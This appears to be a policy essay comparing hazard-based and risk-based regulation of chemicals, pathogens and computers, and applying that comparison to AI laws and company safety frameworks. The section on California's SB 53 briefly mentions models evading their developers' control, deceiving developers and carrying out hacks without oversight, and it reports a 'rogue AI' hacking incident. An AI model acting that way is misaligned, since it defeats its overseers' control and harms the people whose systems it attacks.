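Tonnage is only a rough guide to risk, because it doesn't reflect who lives nearby. A stock of 2,400 tonnes beside a hospital could be in the lower tier while a stock of 2,600 tonnes in open country is in the upper tier. The law deals with location mostly through the duties that apply once a site is covered. For example, authorities must take account of these sites when they plan new housing nearby, and must identify sites so close together that an accident at one could cause or worsen an accident at another.

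### What triggers a rule and what the rule requires

In both transport and storage law, a substance's hazard classification largely determines who is covered, while exposure mainly determines what they must do. A company that ships acetone has to follow the rules for flammable liquids even if it has never had a fire, because acetone burns. Its duties may range from marking a box to keeping the acetone off passenger aircraft. Quantity can also affect who is covered, as it does under Seveso III.

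The regime therefore combines a trigger close to capability-based regulation with requirements that are mostly risk-based. This is practical because a laboratory can test whether a liquid is flammable without predicting where every bottle will go, and the result is the same in every country. Regulators can then adjust the conditions as evidence comes in, as they did with the charge limit for batteries. Under a hazard-based pesticide ban, by contrast, the classification largely determines whether a product is allowed. So someone can support a hazard-based trigger and still oppose banning everything that meets it.

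The weakness is that a classification does not protect anyone until somebody acts on it.

### Beirut

In November 2013 the ship *Rhosus* brought a cargo of ammonium nitrate into the port of Beirut. The cargo was moved into hangar 12 in October 2014, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), and stayed there for nearly six years. On 4 August 2020 a fire in the warehouse detonated the ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed more than 220 people and injured more than 6,500, according to Naharnet's *Nassar says port blast indictment expected in October* (2026). It damaged over half the city.

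Ammonium nitrate had been on international lists of dangerous goods for decades, and guidance on storing it safely already existed. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2021) found that the port of Beirut kept it next to flammable or explosive materials, in a poorly secured hangar surrounded by homes and businesses. The evidence strongly suggested that a number of senior officials, who had been warned repeatedly, foresaw the threat to life and tacitly accepted it. They knew about the hazard but failed to control exposure to it, because they left the ammonium nitrate where it was.

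Hangar 12 held 2,750 tonnes, according to Voice of America's *HRW Report Implicates Top Lebanese Officials in Beirut Blast*. Lebanon is not in the EU, but under the Seveso thresholds, that much off-specification or technical-grade material would have put the hangar in the upper tier. The same amount of fertiliser-grade material would have put it in the lower tier, and the same amount of compound fertiliser would have put it in neither. Upper-tier duties would have made a difference only if someone had written the safety report and an inspector had insisted on moving the stock.

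Supporters of hazard-based rules can fairly cite Beirut, because controls on exposure have to work for as long as the dangerous material exists. A ban on ammonium nitrate would not have depended on port officials staying diligent year after year, but it would have deprived farmers of a widely used fertiliser. Removing this one stock from the port, or at least storing it properly, would have protected the city with far less disruption.

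The courts have been slow to hold anyone responsible. Naharnet reported that the investigating judge, Tarek Bitar, sent the case file to prosecutors in September 2026. On 4 December 2026, MTV Lebanon's *تفجير المرفأ... بالأسماء* reported that Bitar was about to summon some 40 defendants, in the last stage before the indictment.

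## When do regulators restrict something for its potential alone?

Under EU pesticide law, certain classifications are enough to keep a substance off the market, which is not the case under the rules for dangerous goods. American controls on dangerous pathogens and powerful computers are also based on what these things could do, whatever most of their owners intend. All three regimes have run long enough to show where regulating by potential works and where it goes wrong.

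### The pesticide cut-offs

In the EU, the European Commission approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or weed, and national authorities then authorise the products that contain it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) sets out the cut-off criteria, which are properties that normally rule out approval. In the table, category 1A means that scientists know of the effect from human evidence, and 1B that they presume it from animal evidence.

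| Property of the active substance | Can the EU approve it if exposure is negligible? |
|---|---|
| Causes genetic mutations (1A or 1B) | No |
| Causes cancer (1A or 1B) | Yes |
| Harms reproduction (1A or 1B) | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones, with harm to people or wildlife | Yes |
| Persists in the environment and builds up in living things, beyond set limits | No |

One of the numerical limits in the last row covers any substance that has a half-life of more than 180 days in soil and builds up in aquatic animals to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water. With a half-life of 180 days, about 6% of a single spraying would remain in the soil after two years. An estimate of how much the farmer inhales on the day of spraying is of little use for such a substance, because much of the exposure happens later and elsewhere.

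For people, exposure counts as negligible only if farmers use the product in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude human contact, and residues in food stay below a very low default limit. The European Commission (2015) drafted guidance on applying this test. The regulation doesn't define negligible exposure for wildlife, and the campaign group PAN Europe wants officials to interpret it just as strictly, which would rule out almost anything sprayed in an open field. As an emergency exception, the EU can approve some substances that fail the criteria, for up to five years, if nothing else will contain a serious danger to crops (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025).

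Substances that clear the cut-offs must still pass a risk assessment. Regulators set acceptable levels of exposure with a safety margin of at least 100 and compare them with the exposure they expect from realistic use. A separate list of 144 entries bans certain co-formulants (solvents and other added ingredients in a pesticide). The European Commission (2026) describes the list's criteria as "mostly based on hazard properties".

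### Is this unscientific?

The charity PAN UK's *Hazard vs. Risk-Based Approaches to Protecting Health and Environment from Pesticides* (2021) defends the cut-offs with the workplace safety principle that removing a hazard is more reliable than managing it. Protective clothing is the least reliable measure because it works only if people wear it properly every time. A risk assessment that assumes gloves and masks is partly a forecast of how thousands of farmers will behave, in countries that may rarely inspect farms. PAN UK quotes Bjorn Hansen, then head of the European Chemicals Agency, who argued that hazard-based rules are also about risk. He said that when exposure is certain, regulators can stop at the classification because the risk is likely.

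The term "generic risk approach", which many supporters now prefer, reflects Hansen's reasoning. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* recommends this approach for the most harmful chemicals in widely used products. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, accepts that a specific risk assessment can work in a sealed environment where all the routes of exposure are known. Its main example of such assessments failing elsewhere is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It lowered the limit by a factor of about 10 in 2015, then by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, and people kept consuming the chemical throughout. Germany's BfR disagreed with the last cut and proposed a limit 1,000 times as high as EFSA's.

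ChemSec also asserts that there is no example of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people notice when a permitted chemical causes disease, but nobody tests whether a banned one would have been harmless in use.

Doe and colleagues think yes-or-no hazard labels are scientifically defensible only if no exposure is low enough to be harmless. ChemSec believes that many of the worst substances, including those that cause cancer, have no harmless level of exposure. Doe and colleagues reply that it depends on how the substance works. Some carcinogens cause tumours only after repeated injury to a tissue, so a dose too small to injure the tissue should be safe. Much of the scientific disagreement is about whether such a safe dose exists, and the answer may differ between chemicals. Doe and colleagues also report a political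 complaint by Ragnar Löfstedt, a scholar of risk, who suspected countries of using hazard-based laws to ban chemicals that don't matter to their economies and risk-based laws to keep the ones that do.

Scholars disagree about whether the EU system is hazard-based. De Sadeleer (2021), in *Glyphosate as an active substance authorized under EU pesticide regulations*, describes the cut-offs as a shift from risk to hazard, since officials can refuse a substance without working out how much of it people will encounter. De Sadeleer adds that the EU had so far regulated few substances this way. Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, calls it a myth that Europe regulates by hazard. On this reading, the cut-offs are a presumption that very hazardous substances pose too high a risk. An applicant can rebut it by showing that exposure will be low enough.

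Leonelli's reading fits the carcinogens better than the mutagens, because the regulation makes no exception for negligible exposure to mutagens. But it helps explain why the United States had 692 approved active ingredients, compared with 468 in the EU. American law requires regulators to weigh a pesticide's economic benefits against its harms and to refuse it only if the harms are "unreasonable". EU law aims for a higher level of protection, even where this isn't worth the financial cost. Two regulators could therefore agree on all the science and still reach different decisions. PAN UK largely accepts this, describing the EU system as only partly hazard-based and the whole debate as one about how much risk a society will tolerate.

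The cut-offs also depend on regular reviews, because new studies can change a substance's classification. The European Commission has proposed ending fixed renewal dates for most active substances, arguing that routine renewals take up staff who could be assessing newer and safer products. Under the proposal, officials could still order a review at any time. National governments agreed on a more cautious version on 30 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Most approvals would last 15 years at first and 25 after renewal, while low-risk substances would have no end date. The governments also backed cutting the permitted residues of particularly hazardous pesticides to "technical zero" after an impact assessment. This cut would extend the hazard-based approach to imported food.

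PAN Europe objected in *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) that hazardous pesticides would stay in use for longer. In September, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts had asked the European Parliament to pause the reform pending an independent study of its effects, as Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reported. Parliament has put off its vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026).

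### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active substance in Roundup, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

The two bodies had asked different questions. IARC considers whether something can cause cancer under any circumstances. Its categories, like the EU's, rank the strength of the evidence, and red meat is in the same category as glyphosate. As Doe and colleagues point out, IARC renamed its series of reports in 2019 to refer to identifying "hazards" instead of evaluating "risks". EFSA had to advise on whether farmers could use glyphosate safely, so it also set acceptable levels of exposure. In 2016 a joint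 panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through people's diet. That is compatible with IARC's finding, which was about hazard, not risk.

This explanation is incomplete, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. The agencies had looked at different evidence. IARC relied on published studies, including studies of people exposed to commercial weedkillers. EFSA assessed glyphosate without the other ingredients in those products, and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. They also weighed some of the same animal experiments differently.

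If the EU had classified glyphosate as a category 1B carcinogen, the cut-off criteria would almost certainly have required it to end the chemical's use in fields, however small the doses. The dispute over hazard therefore mattered more than any estimate of exposure. The European Chemicals Agency's experts decided against this classification in 2017 and again in 2022. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017, over the opposition of several member states, and for another ten in 2023.

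### Pathogens

A live virus can multiply after it escapes, so no quantity of smallpox virus is small enough to be exempt from control. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory must register before holding any of them, and the FBI vets everyone with access. The rules exempt small amounts of toxins, which can't reproduce, and some weakened strains of pathogens.

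Congress built this system in response to deliberate misuse. In 1995 a man with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail order, and the following year Congress ordered controls on transfers. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people, and in 2002 Congress extended the controls to possession. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the spores. He died before any trial, and a scientific committee found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone a registered laboratory would have had good reason to trust with anthrax.

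Accidents are the other reason for strict control. The last person known to have died of smallpox, in 1978, was a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, now hold the virus with international approval. But controlling the samples gives less protection than it used to. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post.

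A list of known pathogens also can't include one that doesn't exist yet. In 2011 two research teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments hope to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics think the knowledge is not worth the risk of starting a pandemic. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014, resumed in 2017 with case-by-case reviews, and wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

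The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and in others without adequate oversight. It also told agencies to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order defines dangerous research by both what an experiment could produce, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and the possible consequences for society. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies that summer. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline in early September 2025.

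A pause like this is easier to defend than a permanent ban if it is short and gives officials time to sort the dangerous experiments from the rest. The longer it lasts, the more it delays research that would have passed a review.

### Computers

Export lists often describe goods by performance. During and after the Cold War, American officials worried that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Officials could not know how a buyer would use a machine ten years later, so the controls relied on its speed, which any exporter could calculate from the specifications in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

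In the early 1990s the government classed any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996 it sorted countries into tiers. The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

| Date of announcement | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
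| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Officials kept raising it because ordinary computers kept reaching it, and they could not expect to control the sale of machines available in ordinary shops. The limit for military buyers in the same countries was only 2,000 MTOPS until 1999, the year Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop with a row of tanks and boasted that the government classified it as a weapon.

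A 7,000-MTOPS computer was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 1996, and American scientists had designed much of their own arsenal on slower machines. But it had become harder to keep 7,000-MTOPS computers from anyone. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that the system of controls was ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many small computers into a powerful one. The government adopted a new unit of computer performance in 2006, with a limit of 0.75, and had raised the limit to 29 by 2018.

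Thresholds also let manufacturers see exactly what to avoid. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with slower connections and the same processing power. Officials rewrote the rule a year later. Some recent AI laws rely on a similar measure, the amount of computation used to train a model.

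Raising the limit repeatedly may have been reasonable. A limit that rises with the market can still keep the fastest machines from a rival for a few years, which may have been the most officials could hope for. But they have to keep raising it, and each delay burdens sales that no longer need restricting.

### When is potential a good enough reason?

The strongest reason to restrict something for its potential alone is probably that the harm could be irreversible. If regulators underestimate the danger of a pesticide that breaks down in two weeks, they can withdraw it and most of the exposure soon ends. If a laboratory releases smallpox, the damage may be impossible to undo. But delay can also do permanent damage, for example when people die because forbidden research would have produced the vaccine they needed. And people can imagine almost any technology leading to disaster, so it is reasonable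 to expect regulators to describe how it could plausibly cause irreversible harm.

Regulators also have reason to restrict something for its potential when nobody can track exposure to it, because any estimate of risk would be largely guesswork. ChemSec makes this argument about chemicals in consumer products, since nobody knows where all the hazardous ones are used. Sometimes, however, regulators could get the missing data. EU law already requires professional users of pesticides to record the product, dose, time, crop and area, and to keep the records for at least three years. When officials could collect such data cheaply but haven't, a ban penalises farmers for the government's lack of information.

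Deliberate misuse differs from an accident because the person responsible is trying to cause harm. Sri Lanka is the clearest case I know of where hazard-based bans worked and controls on exposure did not.

 

From 1995 Sri Lanka's government banned the pesticides most likely to kill a person who swallowed them, because so many people were using them to end their lives. By 2015 the national suicide rate had fallen by about 70%, and the World Health Organization credits the bans with saving some 93,000 lives. Researchers also tried to control exposure by giving farming households lockable storage boxes, but a trial covering more than 200,000 people found no evidence that the boxes reduced pesticide poisoning. One objection to restricting a product because some people misuse it is that this burdens every honest user, while the few who misuse it may find something else. Many people in Sri Lanka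 did turn to other pesticides, but those were less deadly and more of them survived.

Farmers also lost little from the bans, because they had other products that worked and harvests did not noticeably suffer. By contrast, when South Africa stopped spraying houses with DDT against malaria in 1996, largely out of concern for the environment, one of the main malaria mosquitoes proved resistant to the replacement insecticides. Reported cases rose from about 27,000 in 1996 to more than 64,000 in 2000, although resistance to the malaria drug then in use also contributed. The government brought DDT back in 2000. EU law guards against this kind of mistake when authorities replace one approved pesticide with another. The alternative must be significantly safer and work without significant disadvantages for the user, but bans under the cut-off criteria require no such comparison.

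Finally, hazard is often easier to test than risk. Suppose that 100 pesticides share a hazard classification, but in actual use 20 of them would each kill 50 people a year and the other 80 would kill nobody. Banning all 100 would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If regulators instead assessed the risk of each pesticide and were right 90% of the time, they would ban 18 of the deadly ones and 8 of the harmless ones. The 74 left on the market would include two that together kill 100 people a year.

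The blanket ban therefore saves 100 more lives a year and takes 74 more products away from farmers. It is the better policy if good replacements exist. But if the replacements each kill more than about 1.4 people a year (100 ÷ 74), the ban does more harm than the imperfect assessments. The comparison also assumes that regulators classify the hazard correctly, and experts could not agree on how to classify glyphosate. Finally, it assumes that the classification measures something relevant to the harm. MTOPS, for example, were easy to calculate but a poor guide to who could design a weapon.

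## What do today's AI rules measure: capability, use or harm?

The main AI rules in Europe and the United States apply to a system because of its purpose, the amount of computation used to train it, or its performance on a test of some dangerous ability, not because someone has estimated how much harm it will do. Estimating that harm may then be one of the developer's duties. Dangerous goods law follows a similar order, in which flammability determines who is covered and the size of the bottle, which limits exposure, determines much of what they must do. AI rules make far less use of exposure in setting duties.

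The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The EU's AI Act has separate systems for uses of AI and for general-purpose models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the most powerful models. The executive order is President Trump's instruction to federal agencies, and a company framework is a developer's own safety policy. "Operations" are the individual calculations that computers perform while training a model.

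| Rule | Trigger | What it requires | Does exposure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | A listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants | Risk management, records, human oversight | Partly, through the choice of purposes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Partly, because the Commission can consider the number of users |
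| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports | Only in the company's own assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Only in the company's own assessments |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Nothing compulsory; early access for the government | Partly, through early release to chosen partners |
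| Company frameworks | Mostly capability thresholds | Stronger safeguards, sometimes delay | Partly, through limits on access |

### Two systems in one European law

The AI Act's high-risk tier covers listed purposes, such as marking exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits, along with AI that keeps products such as lifts safe. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee it. A system's purpose gives some indication of exposure, since a program that ranks job applicants is certain to affect some of them. But the Act has no equivalent of the "limited quantity" rule that exempts a small bottle of acetone from most of the paperwork, so a company whose program ranks 50 applicants a year has the same basic duties as one whose program ranks five million.

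Those duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A general-purpose model can write a poem or a computer virus, so lawmakers could not sort such models by purpose. The Act instead places stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", which it ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such abilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors that include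 how many people and businesses use it. Leonelli reads the EU's pesticide cut-offs as a presumption that an applicant can rebut, and this reading fits the 10²⁵ threshold well.

Once covered, a provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Act does not bar a model from the market for having any particular ability. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would achieve little once people have downloaded the weights.

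### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Brookings, a research institute, estimated that about five to eight companies are in this second group.

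Harm appears in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, gives in full. It means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
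- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under the second item, a $2 billion cyberattack appears to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, because a human is overseeing it. A million small frauds would also fall outside it because they are not a single incident.

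The definition also leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless that source is another general-purpose AI model. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. The exception for other AI models prevents companies from excusing their own models by pointing to a rival's. Company frameworks often lack that protection. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

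SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for providing only "disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited some releases and required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Acting early may lock in bad rules, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm, so California requires disclosures now that could inform better rules later.

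The first year exposed a gap in that plan. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind both bills, called the omission a mistake. The law's wording suggests how this can happen. A developer has to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm has to be reported only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The only near miss the law covers is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would usually not have to report a model that broke into another company's database and copied the records.

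Reporting only the incidents that cause serious harm is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. American regulators drew on reports of smoke and fire when they tightened the rules for lithium batteries, and they would have learned much less if airlines had reported only crashes. To estimate the risk from AI models, California also needs reports of break-ins that did little damage. The reports it does receive are confidential, and the state's Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027.

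### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been the closest equivalent in American AI law to the FDA's test for a medicine, except that developers would have judged their own models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to remove the ban and bring the text close to California's SB 53. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to AEI, Illinois has enacted a similar law.

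### A classified test in Washington

Federal policy measures capability more directly. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

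The administration set out the details in a framework that it finalised in August but did not publish. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that neither term is clearly defined. It excludes open-weight models, so the government gets an early look at models that developers could still restrict later, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

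The advantage of secrecy is that developers can't design around a benchmark they have never seen, the way Nvidia designed its A800 chip around published export limits. But developers also can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly. In mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic uncertainties about it, including which models it covers.

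Critics also doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that companies now have good reason to treat requests as orders, which would mean the United States has a capability-based licensing system that Congress never voted on.

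### The companies' own thresholds

Much of the law relies on policies that developers have written for themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development as well. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) added a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release, which resembles the phases of a drug trial.

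Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. The company's researchers run tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also ties safeguards to capabilities. Its 2026 revision kept the threshold but made the consequences of crossing it less certain, because it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate protections were ready. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

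Meta's 2025 framework started from outcomes rather than capabilities. Meta's staff listed catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a dangerous biological weapon, and worked out scenarios that could lead to them. They then asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. If it would, and nothing could reduce the risk in the planned form of release, Meta would stop development. This test takes exposure and existing tools into account, so it is closer to risk-based regulation than a list of abilities is. But "uniquely" makes the test hard to meet. A model that made an attack ten times easier would not meet it if a determined expert could already carry out the attack without the model. The framework covered such cases with a lower risk level for models that provide significant help, which Meta would not release until it had reduced the risk. Meta replaced the document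 in 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores reflect what companies had written down by late 2025, which may differ from what they do, and criteria adapted from nuclear power are a high standard for such a young industry.

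Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the greatest probability of a given harm that a company will accept. A hypothetical example is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. The companies wrote about "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold is in the right place or whether its safeguards are strong enough. Many frameworks also say that a company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development.

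This vagueness now matters legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A violation is hard to prove when a company has promised only to consider something. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and most of the companies covered are far larger.

### Why count computation?

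Training computation is popular with lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts. For most language models, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is enough to trigger the EU's stricter duties but not California's law.

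In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They advise lawmakers to decide first what a rule is for, and to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. SB 53 adopts part of this advice by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation meets the first two criteria well, but a capability test meets the first poorly because nobody can test a model before it exists.

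More computation has generally produced more capable models, which is the main reason to expect computation to work as a proxy for capability, but the relationship is loose. Bommasani and colleagues name DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, among the notable frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek reports training the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use at a time. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

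The gap will tend to widen as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. California's law would cover a model that needs just over 10²⁶ operations today, but a year later another company could build an equally capable model with half as many and not be covered. After a little over three years, the same ability would take only 10²⁵. Earlier export limits on computers failed for a related reason, because powerful machines became too common to control. California's legislators anticipated the problem, noting in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

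Some abilities don't depend much on the size of the training run. Many recent models perform better when they spend longer working on an answer, and that computation happens after training. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, but SB 53 would not cover it at any size because the law applies only to models designed for general use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, which avoids a fixed number. This definition keeps up with the field and would have included R1. It suits the paper's aim of deciding which companies most need outside auditors. It would work less well as a trigger for controlling dangerous abilities, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon is just as dangerous when it is 13 months behind,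 and by then it is probably cheaper and easier to get.

The other measure Bommasani and colleagues mention is the number of users, which comes closer to exposure. It makes sense for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, which will generally hurt more people if a model has ten million users than if it has ten thousand. It is a weak guide to deliberate misuse, because one skilled attacker can do more damage than a million students using the model for homework. The number of users is also unknown before release, and may never be known for a model that people run on their own machines.

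## Should AI rules attach to the model or to what people do with it?

When a bank uses a general-purpose AI model to decide who gets a loan, lawmakers can place legal duties on the bank or on the company that trained the model. A rule on use would make the bank check its decisions for discrimination, while a rule on the model would bind the developer however its customers use the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) observe in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that supporters of each approach think it is better for innovation. Those who favour rules on use want developers to be free to experiment without licences, while those who favour rules on models want to put the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use AI as they like.

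Whether rules attach to the model or to its use is a separate question from whether they are based on risk or potential, though the two overlap. The EU's ban on social scoring is a rule on use, but it applies without anyone estimating the harm in a particular case. A rule on models can account for exposure, for example by letting a developer release a model to a small group first.

### Can a developer answer for every use?

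Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued for rules on use in April 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard says that the creator of a model, like the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, cannot guarantee that nobody will ever use the product to do harm. He argues that if the law made developers liable for misuse, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could create general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

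A rule on models can require developers to test for a few known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, even though nobody can foresee every use of a model. The largest companies already run such tests. The developer of a hosted model can also see what its customers ask for, unlike the maker of a calculator, so Howard's comparison fits open-weight models better. A law can exempt small companies from most duties, as SB 53 does, although a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's.

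In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, makes a similar argument from history. It says that past laws regulated the browsers and websites people use and left the underlying technical protocols alone. But a protocol only carries data, whereas a model can supply a skill that an attacker lacks.

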